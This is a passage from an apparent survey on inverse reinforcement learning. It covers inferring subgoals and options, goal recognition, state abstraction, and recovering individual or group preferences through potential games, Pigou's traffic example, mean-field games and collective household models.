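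A reward at each subgoal is not enough, because the order matters. In one example from Krishnan and colleagues, an agent has to visit one place and then another, and both trips go through the same narrow passage. The right direction in the passage depends on whether the agent has already made the first visit. They therefore add a list of completed subgoals to the state. For three subgoals, the list has three yes-or-no entries and replaces the agent's whole history. They then apply maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to the enlarged state, which gives a separate local reward for each stage of the task.

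They evaluated these rewards by measuring how quickly a new agent could learn the task from them. After 1,250 practice attempts at parking, the agent succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the baseline without segments. When they hid the car's speed, it succeeded 86 per cent of the time after 2,000 attempts, compared with less than 10 per cent for the baseline. They report that the agent needed about two-thirds fewer steps than the baseline to reach 60 per cent success, but only 32 per cent fewer to reach 80 per cent.

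Segments can also hinder learning. Krishnan and colleagues built a maze with only one path through it, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could already recover. Adding segments made learning 60 per cent slower.

### Learning both levels together

In *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022) learn two policies at the same time. The high-level policy chooses the current option from the state and the previous option, and the low-level policy chooses an action from the state and the current option. As in the adversarial methods for Markov games, the reward comes from a classifier, but this one takes the options as input as well as the states and actions.

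The recorded behaviour doesn't include options, so the method has to infer them. One network estimates which options produced the recorded actions, and the rest of the system trains as if those estimates were correct. The improved policies then help the first network make better estimates, and the two steps alternate.

This could still end with options that mean nothing, because a low-level policy flexible enough to do the whole task can ignore them. Chen and colleagues therefore add a term that favours options an observer could recognise from the movements they produce. They tested the method on three simulated robots and repeated the training three times for each. The scores are the average task rewards:

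| Task | Demonstrator | Full method | Without the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 3,140 | 3,502 | 1,841 |
| Two-legged walker | 5,318 | 4,354 | 3,951 |
| Four-legged robot that has to push a box aside | 116 | 114 | 82 |

The added term improves the robots' performance. But the demonstrators were simulated robots trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that normally learns one policy without options, so there may have been no options to recover. The hopping robot also scored higher than its demonstrator, so it did not copy the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly.

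### Useful subgoals and the agent's own goals

Krishnan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both ask how well a new agent performs the task. Training such an agent is one of the two original uses of inverse reinforcement learning, and for parking a car it may be enough. The other use is to find out what the demonstrator wants, and a subgoal can help a learner a great deal even if the demonstrator never had that goal. For example, a change in a driver's motion may mark either the end of a stage in her plan or just a bend in the road.

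*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) points out that the definition of an option doesn't require an objective, although many researchers build options that each have one. The man's detour could be a habit with no purpose beyond getting him to work, so evidence that he chooses it as a unit would not show that he values anything on the way.

Even when an option has an objective, the agent may not want that objective for its own sake. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) describes a common design in which a high-level manager receives the reward for the task, while a low-level worker receives a separate *pseudo-reward* for progress towards the current subgoal. Suppose a woman on the tenth floor takes the lift down and leaves the building. Her worker receives a pseudo-reward for reaching the lift, but she wants the lift only as a way to get out. If she started on the ground floor,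 she would walk straight out. A robot that had learned from her to collect one reward at the lift and another at the exit would go to the lift first, even from the ground floor.

Observing her start on the ground floor helps separate the subgoal of reaching the lift from the purpose it served. If she still goes to the lift, she may want something there or be acting from habit. Demonstrations that all start on the tenth floor don't distinguish these explanations, however many there are.

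Sometimes the observer can ask for the goal instead of inferring it. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) studies experts who can name the next subgoal as well as demonstrate the actions, so the learner doesn't have to guess where one subgoal ends and the next begins. *SPLASH!* (2025) avoids the same problem by having people choose from a list of ready-made routines and recording their choices. But people can choose only what is on the list, so an observer would still not know which routines they would have used if left to themselves.

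### Plans that could have been simpler

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) try to infer a demonstrator's purpose from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes explanations as short computer programs. A program might specify that all the utensils should go into the pot, upright and in order of size. A robot planner then works out how a person with that purpose would probably move. Explanations that make the demonstration more likely score higher and receive more weight, and the vision-language model uses the scores to propose better programs in the next round.

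As in Cundy and Filan's model, the observer doesn't see the plan behind the movements, so the method adds up the probabilities of several possible plans. People in this model prefer plans they can easily carry out in many ways to plans that depend on one lucky movement. Similarly, the man takes the five-block route because he is less likely to get lost on it.

The planner also generates plans that the demonstrator could have used but didn't. The observer needs these because a detour is evidence of a subgoal only if there was a better direct route. If roadworks had closed the direct route to the man's office, his detour would not be evidence that any place along it was a subgoal.

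The same comparison can reveal requirements that are easy to overlook. Suppose a demonstrator moves a full mug to a coaster and keeps it upright. Both "put the mug on the coaster" and "put it there without tipping it" explain this. If only one in 20 of the easy ways to move the mug would have kept it upright, the demonstration is 20 times as likely under the second explanation. Such fractions are hard to estimate from a limited number of simulated movements, so the method adds one requirement at a time and multiplies the results.

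Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on tabletop tasks, in simulation and with a real robot arm. They compared it with methods in which a vision-language model plans without checking whether its explanation makes the demonstration rational. In new layouts with new objects, the method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration and 28 points higher after three. The researchers also scored separately whether the inferred program matches the demonstrator's intention, whether it leads to the right plan, and whether the robot carries out the plan. Separate scores are useful because a robot that drops a mug may still have inferred the task correctly. The reported gains are in task success, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the inferred programs match the demonstrator's intention.

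*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) measures how often its method identifies the right goal. The method uses a hierarchy that breaks larger tasks, such as making soup, into smaller ones, such as picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. For each possible goal, it compares the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan for that goal overall. If the first plan is much worse, that counts against the goal, because someone pursuing it would probably have acted differently. An earlier method by Höller and colleagues chose the goal with the shortest plan that fitted the observed actions, even if that goal had a much shorter plan that didn't fit them.

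In their kitchen test, a simulated cook prepares one of 1,080 possible meals. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the observer sees every action up to a certain point:

| Share of the actions seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, first choice correct | 10.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| Earlier method | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| New method, true goal among its five candidates | 22.3 | 72.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

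The new method is better early on, when a guess is most useful to someone who wants to help the cook, but worse later. By the later stages the true goal is always among the five candidates, so the mistakes there come from the ranking. Ranking the same candidates only by plan length gave the right goal 91.3 per cent of the time at the last stage. The new method may rank goals wrongly because its planner returns the shortest plan for each goal, which, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, may not be the most probable one.

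The observer in this test also has a complete list of meals and recipes. When a cook does something that isn't in a meal's recipe, such as picking up a plate while making soup, the earlier method rules that meal out. Zhang and colleagues show how to lower the meal's probability instead, but this requires a kind of planner that is not widely available.

### When the description of the state is too coarse

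All these methods also depend on how the observer describes the agent's situation. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a *state abstraction* as a function that groups detailed states by assigning each one to an abstract state. For example, an observer of a coat shop might record "more than fifty coats left" instead of the exact number.

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a range of ways to group states, set out by Li and colleagues in 2006. The finest groups two states together only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. An agent then has no reason to treat the two states differently. A reward defined on the groups can therefore explain the detailed actions exactly, unless the agent breaks ties between equally good actions using a detail the grouping leaves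 out.

The coarsest grouping in that range combines all states in which the agent has the same best action. A reward on these groups can also fit the behaviour perfectly if the observer gives the shopkeeper a reward of 1 for cutting prices in the states where she cuts them and for holding prices in the states where she holds them. But this only restates the policy, much like saying that the losing chess player wants to make exactly the moves he makes. Under this reward, the shopkeeper would have no reason to change her prices if the shop's rent doubled.

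What the observer can explain also depends on whether she groups only the rewards or the environment as well. Suppose two street corners look the same, but the man's office is to the left of one and to the right of the other. She can give both corners the same reward and still explain why he turns left at one and right at the other, as long as she keeps the full map. If her map also treats them as one place, he will seem to turn at random. Similarly, *Leveraging class abstraction for commonsense reinforcement learning via residual policy gradient methods* (2022) warns that a policy learned on grouped states may not be optimal in the detailed environment unless the grouping meets certain consistency conditions.

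The most serious errors occur when a group hides something the agent cares about. Suppose another man can take a short route or a long one, and a fierce dog is loose on the short route two mornings in five. The short route is better for him by 3 when the dog is absent, and the long route is better by 10 when it is there. At $\lambda=1$ he takes the long route on 5 per cent of mornings without the dog and almost all mornings with it, so he takes it on 43 per cent of mornings overall.

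An observer who doesn't know about the dog puts all the mornings in one group. From the 43 per cent, she infers that the short route is better for him by $\ln(0.57/0.43)$, or about 0.3. She concludes that he hardly cares which way he goes, when in fact he cares a great deal every morning. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines the reward of a group as a weighted average of the rewards of the states in it. Here that average is $0.4\times10-0.6\times3=2.2$ in favour of the *long* route. Her figure has the opposite sign because a frequency can't exceed 100 per cent, so it barely reflects the strength of his fear.

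If the dog's owner moves away, she will predict that he still takes the long route on 43 per cent of mornings, when the true figure is 5 per cent. Observing more mornings with the same dog would only make her more confident in the wrong figure.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that features inevitably miss some of what an expert cared about, so the observer needs a way to detect omissions. One sign is a pattern in the order of the choices. If the man were making independent mistakes, his route on Monday would not help predict his route on Tuesday, but if the owner lets the dog out for a week at a time, the long routes will fall on consecutive days.

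An unfinished option produces a similar pattern, because each step depends on an earlier choice. To the observer, the option in progress is another fact missing from her description of the state. Krishnan and colleagues' list of completed subgoals supplies such a fact, as does the previous option in Chen and colleagues' policies. The two explanations differ in how long the dependence should last. A habit he chooses afresh each morning links the turns within one walk, while the dog links one morning's walk to the next.

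## When does a group act as one agent, and what does it maximise?

Observers often have records only of a group's total behaviour. An economist may know how much milk a town buys but not who buys it, and a traffic engineer may count cars without knowing the drivers. Either could treat the group as one agent and try to infer its preferences. This works only if a single utility function fits the total behaviour. Even then, that function may be a poor guide to what is good for the members.

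### A town as a single shopper

Ann spends half of every dollar on milk and Ben spends a fifth. If Ann always receives a third of their joint income, together they spend 30 per cent of it on milk, as a single shopper with fixed tastes might. If Ann's share rises to half, they spend 35 per cent on milk. An observer who sees only the totals would conclude that the shopper had come to like milk more, although neither Ann's tastes nor Ben's have changed.

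In 1953 the economist Terence Gorman worked out when the division of income makes no difference to the totals. At any given prices, everybody must spend an extra dollar in the same way. Ann may buy more milk than Ben, but if she spends 30 cents of an extra dollar on it, so must he. The highest utility that person $i$ can reach at prices $p$ with income $m_i$ then has the form

$$v_i(p,m_i)=a_i(p)+b(p)\,m_i,$$

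where $b$ is the same for everybody. Adding these up gives $\sum_i a_i(p)+b(p)M$, where $M$ is total income. This is the utility of a *representative consumer*, an imaginary person whose purchases equal the group's. It stays the same when a dollar passes from a poor member to a rich one, so an observer can't use it to judge how fairly the group divides its income.

Outside Gorman's case, a group of consistent people can look inconsistent. The shopper in the earlier example bought two litres of milk when milk was more expensive and two loaves when bread was. No single person with consistent preferences who prefers more to less would do that, but a couple could. For example, he might buy only milk and get paid \$4 in the first week, while she buys only bread and gets paid \$4 in the second.

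Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s that a group of rational shoppers can produce almost any pattern of market demand. The pattern is a rule for how much of each good the market wants to buy or sell on balance at each set of prices. If the rule is continuous, depends only on relative prices, and keeps planned purchases and sales equal in value, then some group of well-behaved shoppers has total demand that follows it exactly, at least while no price is close to zero. The proof relies on choosing the shoppers' tastes and possessions freely, so demand in real markets may be much more regular. But an observer who knows only that every shopper is rational has no reason to expect the market to behave like one rational person.

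### Harsanyi's weighted sum

A group can also decide as a body, like a committee choosing between risky plans. Suppose that the committee and each of its members rank plans by expected utility, that they all use the same probabilities, and that the committee is indifferent whenever all its members are. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the committee's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

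$$U=\sum_i w_i u_i+c.$$

If the committee also favours any plan that some members prefer and none oppose, the weights can all be positive.

Two coin tosses show where the sum comes from. One toss gives prizes to both Ann and Ben or to neither. The other gives a prize to exactly one of them. Ann and Ben each have an even chance of a prize under either toss, so if they care only about their own prizes, both are indifferent between the tosses and the committee must be too. Its utility for two prizes plus its utility for none must therefore equal its utility for a prize to Ann alone plus its utility for a prize to Ben alone. If its utility for no prizes is zero, its utility for two prizes is the sum of its utilities for each prize alone, with no bonus for equality.

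Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a reasonable group might care how it reaches an outcome. With one prize and equal weights, Harsanyi's committee is indifferent between giving the prize to Ann and tossing a coin to choose between Ann and Ben. Many people would prefer the coin toss because it gives Ben a chance. A committee that shares this preference does not maximise expected utility, so Harsanyi's theorem does not cover it.

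The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. The members' choices can't determine them either, because each member's utility function can be rescaled separately without changing that member's choices. If the members disagree about probabilities, the committee first needs a way to combine their beliefs, such as logarithmic pooling.

A committee that maximises a positively weighted sum of its members' payoffs never chooses a plan when another would be better for every member. Players who each choose for themselves often end up with such a plan. In the price game, both firms charge the low price in equilibrium, though both would earn more if both charged the high one. The equilibrium therefore doesn't maximise any positively weighted sum of their profits.

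### Potential functions

The two firms still behave as if they were maximising something. A potential function is a single function of joint play whose change equals each player's own gain from deviating. In the price game, a firm gains 4 by cutting its price alone and 3 by cutting it after its rival has. Starting from zero when both prices are high, the potential is therefore 4 after one cut and 7 after two:

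| | Potential | Combined profit | Combined utility in the altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| One low | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Both low | 7 | 10 | 10 |

The last column shows the altered game, in which each firm loses 8 whenever the other charges the high price. An observer who treated the industry as one agent would infer the same goal in both games, and a price war would serve that goal best. A price war is the worst outcome for the two firms together in the original game but the best in the altered one. The two games have the same potential because they differ only in the nonstrategic component, which the potential leaves out.

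Many games have no potential. When the parking inspector is patrolling, the driver gains by switching to paying. The inspector then gains by staying away, the driver by not paying, and the inspector by patrolling again. A potential would have to rise at each of these four steps and still end at its starting value, which is impossible. For smooth utilities, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a test based on mixed derivatives. When two firms choose quantities, the test requires each firm's output to have the same effect on the other firm's marginal profit.

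The players in a game with a potential may not reach the potential's maximum. In the stag hunt, the potential is 2 when both hunters hunt stag, −1 when they split and 0 when both hunt hare. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria, but only the first maximises the potential. But if the potential is smooth and strictly concave, play is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it maximises the potential.

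### Pigou's two roads

In an example that goes back to Arthur Pigou's work of 1920, a large group of drivers choose between a wide road, which always takes an hour, and a narrow one, which takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use it. The narrow road is faster until everybody is on it, so selfish drivers all take it, and each spends an hour driving.

Suppose for a moment that there are ten drivers and that they join the narrow road one at a time. The first finds that it takes 0.1 hours, the second 0.2, and so on up to 1. These figures add up to 5.5 hours, which is the potential. The total time on the road is 10 hours, because each new arrival also slows down those already there. With a very large number of drivers, and all times divided by that number, the potential and the total travel time become

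$$\Phi(x)=(1-x)+\frac{x^2}{2},\qquad T(x)=(1-x)+x^2.$$

The slope of $\Phi$ is $x-1$, the difference between the two roads for a single driver. It is negative until $x=1$, so the potential is lowest when everybody takes the narrow road. The slope of $T$ is $2x-1$, because it also counts the delay a driver causes to others. Total travel time is therefore lowest at $x=\tfrac12$:

| Share on the narrow road | Potential | Total travel time |
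|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the drivers split evenly, half still take an hour, as they do at the equilibrium, and the other half take only 30 minutes. The equilibrium traffic therefore does not minimise any weighted sum of the drivers' travel times with positive weights, although each driver minimises his own.

Now suppose an observer treats the traffic as one agent. As a changing speed limit alters the time on the wide road to $c$ hours, where $c$ is at most 1, she sees a share $c$ of the drivers take the narrow road. A single agent minimising $c(1-x)+g(x)$ would behave like this only if $g(x)=x^2/2$, plus a constant, so she has recovered the potential. If she interprets $g$ as the total time that drivers spend on the narrow road, she gets half the true figure.

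Her advice would then be wrong. If the wide road again took an hour, a narrow-road toll that drivers dislike as much as half an hour's delay would move half of them to the wide road. By her measure, travel would get worse, from 0.5 to 0.625, so she would advise against the toll. But total travel time would fall by a quarter, and if the toll money went back to the drivers, they would be better off on average.

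### Inferring rewards in large populations

In a mean-field game, many identical agents share an environment, and each agent's reward depends on how the population is distributed over the states. An equilibrium is a policy and a distribution such that the policy is a best response to the distribution, and the distribution is the one that results when every agent follows the policy.

In *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017) inferred rewards for a population of social media users. The state is the share of users on each topic, the action is a table of the rates at which users switch between topics, and the reward is the average across the population. This treats the population as a single decision-maker, so the observer can use ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Their model predicted the population's activity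 better than the methods they compared it with.

*Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this approach is valid only if the agents cooperate fully. A single user takes the future popularity of each topic as given, because one person's switch barely affects it. A controller who could move a tenth of all users at once would take into account how the move would change the topics' popularity and everybody's later rewards. Good predictions don't show that the users behave like such a controller, since the potential also predicts the traffic in Pigou's example perfectly.

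Let $J(\mu,\pi)$ be an agent's expected return from policy $\pi$ when the population's distribution over time is $\mu$, and let $\mu^E$ and $\pi^E$ be the observed distribution and policy. Population-level inference looks for a reward that makes the left-hand gap zero, and individual-level inference looks for one that makes the right-hand gap zero:

$$\max_{\mu,\pi}J(\mu,\pi)-J(\mu^E,\pi^E),\qquad \max_{\pi}J(\mu^E,\pi)-J(\mu^E,\pi^E).$$

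On the left, the distribution changes with the policy, as if everyone switched together, while on the right it stays fixed as one agent considers switching. With the true travel times on Pigou's roads, the left gap is $-0.75-(-1)=0.25$ and the right gap is 0, so population-level inference rejects the drivers' true reward and individual-level inference accepts it.

Chen and colleagues also say that the social optimum is the best of the equilibria and that a unique equilibrium is always socially optimal. Pigou's roads are a counterexample to both claims, because the optimal halfway split is not an equilibrium. If anything, this strengthens their case against population-level inference, which can fail even when there is only one equilibrium.

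The researchers tested the individual-level and population-level methods on five simulated games with 100 agents each. To judge an inferred reward, they computed the best behaviour for the whole population under that reward and compared it with the best behaviour under the true reward. In the three games without full cooperation, including the spread of malware and rock-paper-scissors, the individual-level method came close to the true optimum and the population-level method strayed further from it. Both did well in the two cooperative games, but the individual-level method needed fewer recordings, because each recording contains 100 individual histories and only one history of the population. When the researchers changed the transition probabilities, the population-level method again had much larger errors in the non-cooperative games.

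Their theoretical guarantee is modest because, with enough data, both the true reward and a reward of zero everywhere close the right-hand gap. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, narrow the choice by looking for the most random policy that keeps the population at its observed distribution and matches the average features of its behaviour. In simulations of malware and consumer choice, the resulting policies closely matched the observed ones. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) also looks for the individual reward. For a class of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (2026) gives conditions under which the mean and covariance of the population's states over time alone determine the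 agents' control rule locally, meaning that no other rule close to it fits.

Real populations may lie between selfishness and full cooperation. Suppose each of Pigou's drivers counts the delay he causes to others at a fraction $\alpha$ of his own. The two roads are then equally good for him when $x+\alpha x=1$, so a share $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the drivers take the narrow road. As a group they minimise

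$$(1-x)+(1+\alpha)\frac{x^2}{2},$$

which is the potential at $\alpha=0$ and total travel time at $\alpha=1$. If 80 per cent take the narrow road, $\alpha$ is 0.25.

This calculation requires the observer to know how travel time on the narrow road rises with traffic. If the road took $1.25x$ hours, selfish drivers would also put 80 per cent of the traffic there. She could time the cars to find out, but some costs, such as the effort of working, are harder to measure. *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (2026) studies how to infer altruism and labour costs together, and proves identification results for both when the observer sees the equilibrium. Extending this to partially observed behaviour remains an open problem.

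### One agent as a crowd

An observer can use the same mathematics to treat one agent as a population. Suppose a woman eats out on a share $x$ of evenings and the pleasure wears off with repetition, so eating out at that rate is worth $x-x^2$ to her. She does best by eating out half the time. A fixed reward per evening can't explain this choice, because with a fixed reward she would go every evening, never go, or not care how often she went.

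Suppose instead that each evening is replaced by a different person in a large crowd, and that eating out is worth $1-2x$ to each person when a share $x$ of the crowd eats out. If fewer than half eat out, those at home would gain by joining them, and if more than half do, those eating out would gain by staying home. The crowd is therefore in equilibrium only when half eat out, which is the same share as in the woman's best plan.

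Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, prove this in general. Let $d$ again be the shares of discounted time that an agent spends in each state taking each action, and let the agent maximise a concave function $F(d)$. Because $F$ is concave, $d$ is optimal exactly when

$$\nabla F(d)\cdot(d'-d)\le 0\quad\text{for every possible } d'.$$

We can read $\nabla F(d)$, the list of slopes of $F$, as the reward each member of a population receives when the population's behaviour is $d$. The inequality then means that no member can gain by deviating alone, so the population is in equilibrium. Pigou's traffic example is a one-step case with $F=-\Phi$.

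Çelikok and colleagues use this result to show that inferring such an agent's reward is an inverse game problem. Their example is a ship's captain who can sail to port A, B or C, worth 10, 5 and 1 to him, while sailing into shark-infested waters is worth −100. Nothing in the environment is random, so a captain who never made mistakes would take the direct path to A. But this captain is tired and knows that he may stray off course, so he takes a safer route to B. For example, if he would run into the sharks once in 20 trips to A, sailing for A would be worth only $0.95\times10-0.05\times100=4.5$ to him.

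The captain's true reward is not in the standard feasible set. Every reward in that set makes his trips to B at least as good as a trip to A, but under his true reward a trip to A would earn more. More data won't help, since Çelikok and colleagues assume that the observer already knows his policy exactly.

They model the captain as maximising his reward minus a cost for departing from a low-effort habit. The cost depends on how often he does each thing, so his objective is concave instead of linear. If $d^E$ is his observed behaviour, a reward function $R$, which may now depend on $d$ as well as on the state and action, is feasible when

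$$\max_{d'}\,d'\cdot R(d^E)-d^E\cdot R(d^E)=0.$$

This is the individual-level test from mean-field games. The observer fixes the rewards at the values they take under the captain's actual habits, then checks that no other way of sailing would earn more reward. The captain's $R$ contains the true values of the ports and sharks, and a penalty for anything he does more often than his low-effort habit would lead him to. With these penalties included, his course passes the test.

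The new feasible set includes the true explanation, but it also includes the false one, a reward that makes B the best port and ignores $d$. To tell a careful captain from one who likes B, the observer needs to know something about the captain's habit and how hard it is for him to depart from it. Çelikok and colleagues report no experiments. They show that Goktas and colleagues' algorithm can find a nearly feasible reward if the captain's possible gain from changing course is convex in the reward's parameters and the rewards are smooth in them. But they don't guarantee that a small error in the estimated policy causes only a small error in the feasible set.

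### Who is on the same team?

So far the observer has known which agents to group together. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) infer the groups using a model called Composable Team Hierarchies. It builds each agent's plan from three operations. *Joint planning* treats a team as one agent that maximises the sum of its members' rewards, which is Harsanyi's formula with equal weights. *Best response* finds the best policy for a single agent. *Replacement* treats some agents' predicted policies as part of the environment for the others.

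The observer can combine these operations. To model a hunter who expects two others to cooperate against him, she starts with a simple guess about his behaviour and makes it part of the environment. She then plans jointly for the other two, makes their plan part of the environment, and finds the hunter's best response. For each hierarchy, she calculates how likely the observed moves are, assuming that players are more likely to choose better moves, and uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about which hierarchy is correct.

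Suppose a hunter stands between a hare worth 1 and a stag that he can't catch alone. If he is acting alone, he walks towards the stag with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27, at $\lambda=1$. If he and another hunter plan jointly for a stag worth 20, he almost certainly walks towards it. These figures ignore discounting and his other possible moves. One step towards the stag therefore raises the probability that the hunters are a team from 50 to 79 per cent, and a second raises it to 93 per cent.

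Shum and colleagues showed nine short scenes to 37 people in the United States. Each scene had three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth one point, and at least two hunters had to reach a stag together to share 20 points. At three moments in each scene, the participants rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The correlation between their average ratings and the model's was 0.90. It fell to 0.86 when the model used only the most likely hierarchy instead of averaging over all of them. In one scene, a hunter seemed to be following another towards a stag and then turned back for a hare, and the participants' ratings and the model's both changed accordingly.

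The participants also predicted the hunters' next moves. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with theirs, compared with 0.38 for a model in which each hunter responds to less sophisticated opponents and nobody plans jointly. The participants were generally less confident than the model, and in one scene they inferred cooperation sooner. Giving cooperation a higher prior probability brought the model closer to their judgements in that scene.

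These results measure the model's agreement with people, who may be wrong about teams. The model is also given every hunter's reward and assumes that a team maximises the sum, so it infers who belongs to a team but not what the team wants. It needs much more computation as groups grow, because there are more ways to divide the agents into teams. Three agents can be divided in five ways (counting an agent who acts alone as a team of one), and ten agents in 115,975.

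The stag hunt is also a weak test of whether hunters form a team. Two selfish hunters who each expect the other to come would also hunt the stag together, since half a stag is worth 10 and a hare 1. Pigou's roads would distinguish the two cases better, because a team of drivers would split evenly and selfish drivers would not. In the price game, a team would charge the high price, and selfish firms that met only once would charge the low one. If they meet every week, selfish firms may also keep their prices high for fear of starting a price war, and a regulator who sees only the prices may mistake them for a cartel.

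## Can members' goals be recovered from a group's behaviour?

Ann and Ben are choosing where to live together along a ten-kilometre road. Ann wants kilometre 0, Ben wants kilometre 10, and each one's loss is the square of the distance from their preferred location. If they minimise 0.6 times Ann's loss plus 0.4 times Ben's, they settle at kilometre 4. A couple with the same weights who want kilometres 2 and 7 would also settle there, and so would a woman living alone who wants kilometre 4.

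More choices of this kind would not help the observer. At kilometre $x$, the weighted losses are

| Who decides | Weighted loss |
|---|---|
| Couple who want 0 and 10 | $(x-4)^2+24$ |
| Couple who want 2 and 7 | $(x-4)^2+6$ |
| Woman who wants 4 | $(x-4)^2$ |

All three rank every place by its distance from kilometre 4. If everything between kilometres 1 and 6 were taken, all three would move to kilometre 6. The constants 24 and 6, which measure how much the members give up by living together, never affect a choice.

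A change in the weights does help to recover the ideal points. If Ben gets an equal say, the first couple moves to kilometre 5 and the second to 4.5, while the woman stays at 4. An observer who knows the weights before and after the change can then solve two equations for a couple's two ideal points. If the observer doesn't know the weights, a move from 4 to 5 doesn't identify the first couple, because the second would make the same move if the weight of Ben's counterpart rose from 0.4 to 0.6.

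### Households that bargain

Economists have studied this problem mainly in families, where surveys record what a household buys but rarely who consumes it. Their *collective* model assumes that the members reach an efficient outcome, meaning that no other affordable purchases would make one of them better off without making another worse off. It does not specify how they bargain. A two-person household then behaves as if it maximised

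$$\mu(p,y,z)\,U_A+\big(1-\mu(p,y,z)\big)\,U_B,$$

where $p$ is the list of prices, $y$ is total spending, and $z$ stands for anything else that affects the members' bargaining power. In Harsanyi's sum the weights were fixed. If they were fixed here too, the household would act like one person, and its purchases could not reveal that it had two members.

The *Slutsky matrix* can show whether the weights change. Its entry $S_{ij}$ is the change in purchases of good $i$ when the price of good $j$ rises and the household gets just enough extra money to afford its old purchases. For a single person who maximises utility, the matrix is symmetric, so with this compensation, a rise in the price of milk changes purchases of bread as much as an equal rise in the price of bread changes purchases of milk.

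Now suppose that Ann works at a dairy, so a higher milk price raises her pay and gives her more say. Milk costs 2 and bread 3, and her extra say leads the couple to buy 0.3 litres more milk and 0.2 loaves less bread. The price of bread doesn't change either person's say. The effect of the milk price on bread is therefore 0.2 lower than the effect of the bread price on milk, so the two effects are no longer symmetric.

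But it fails in a regular way. A price can disturb the symmetry only by moving the weight, and a given shift in weight always changes purchases in the same proportions. So

$$S=\Sigma+uv^{\mathsf T},$$

where $\Sigma$ is symmetric, $u$ lists the effect of the weight on each purchase, and $v$ lists the effect of each compensated price rise on the weight. Every column of $uv^{\mathsf T}$ is a multiple of $u$, which is what it means for a matrix to have rank one.

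Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, derived the condition that a couple's Slutsky matrix is the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank one, and tested it on surveys of household spending in Canada. The data rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, and did not reject the weaker condition for couples. The comparison with single people is the most persuasive evidence, because poor data or a badly chosen demand formula would probably have produced asymmetry among them as well. The couples' result on the weaker condition is less persuasive, since a looser condition is easier to meet. With four goods or fewer, the condition excludes nothing, because any Slutsky matrix that adds up properly already has this form.

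For a group of $M$ members, the extra matrix can have rank up to $M-1$, and the rank condition restricts demand only if there are at least $2M+1$ goods, or eleven for a family of five. This fits the earlier result that a large market can have almost any pattern of demand. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *Characterizing Group Behavior*, prove that conditions of this kind are also sufficient locally, so demand that meets them near a given point could have come from an efficient group. They also show that one cannot tell from a group's demand whether its members share a good or divide it, for example whether a couple use their petrol to drive to work together or separately.

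### Goods that only one member consumes

Passing such a test shows only that some set of members could have produced the purchases. In *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, Chiappori and Ekeland (2009) show that the observer can't find out what the members want in the general model. But if for each member there is at least one good that only the others consume, the observer can, apart from exceptional cases, recover enough to judge how well off each member is.

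A simple case shows how this works. Clara drinks wine and never eats meat, while David eats meat and never drinks wine. Each controls part of the household budget and always divides it among goods in the same proportions. One year the government starts paying their child allowance to Clara instead of David, which leaves their total income unchanged:

| Share of the household's spending | Before | After |
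|---|---|---|
| Wine | 12% | 15% |
| Meat | 24% | 20% |
| Bread | 26% | 30% |

Let $a$ be the fraction of her money that Clara spends on wine, and $d$ the fraction of his that David spends on meat. Before the change, Clara controlled $0.12/a$ of the budget and David $0.24/d$. These must add up to one, and so must the figures for the following year:

$$\frac{0.12}{a}+\frac{0.24}{d}=1,\qquad \frac{0.15}{a}+\frac{0.20}{d}=1.$$

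The solution is $a=0.3$ and $d=0.4$, so Clara's share of the budget rose from 40 to 50 per cent. The observer can now divide up the bread as well. Clara spends half her money on it and David a tenth of his.

If the observer didn't know who avoids what, other answers would fit. For example, Clara's share of the budget might have risen from 50 to 70 per cent, while she spent 19.5 per cent of her money on wine and David spent 4.5 per cent of his. The same ambiguity arose with the couple who moved from kilometre 4 to 5. If the division of the budget had not changed, the observer would have had one equation for two unknowns.

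The calculation is correct only if the exclusion holds, that is, if David spends nothing on wine. If he spends 3 per cent of his money on it, the observer will wrongly conclude that Clara controls 46 per cent of the budget before the change and 55 per cent after it.

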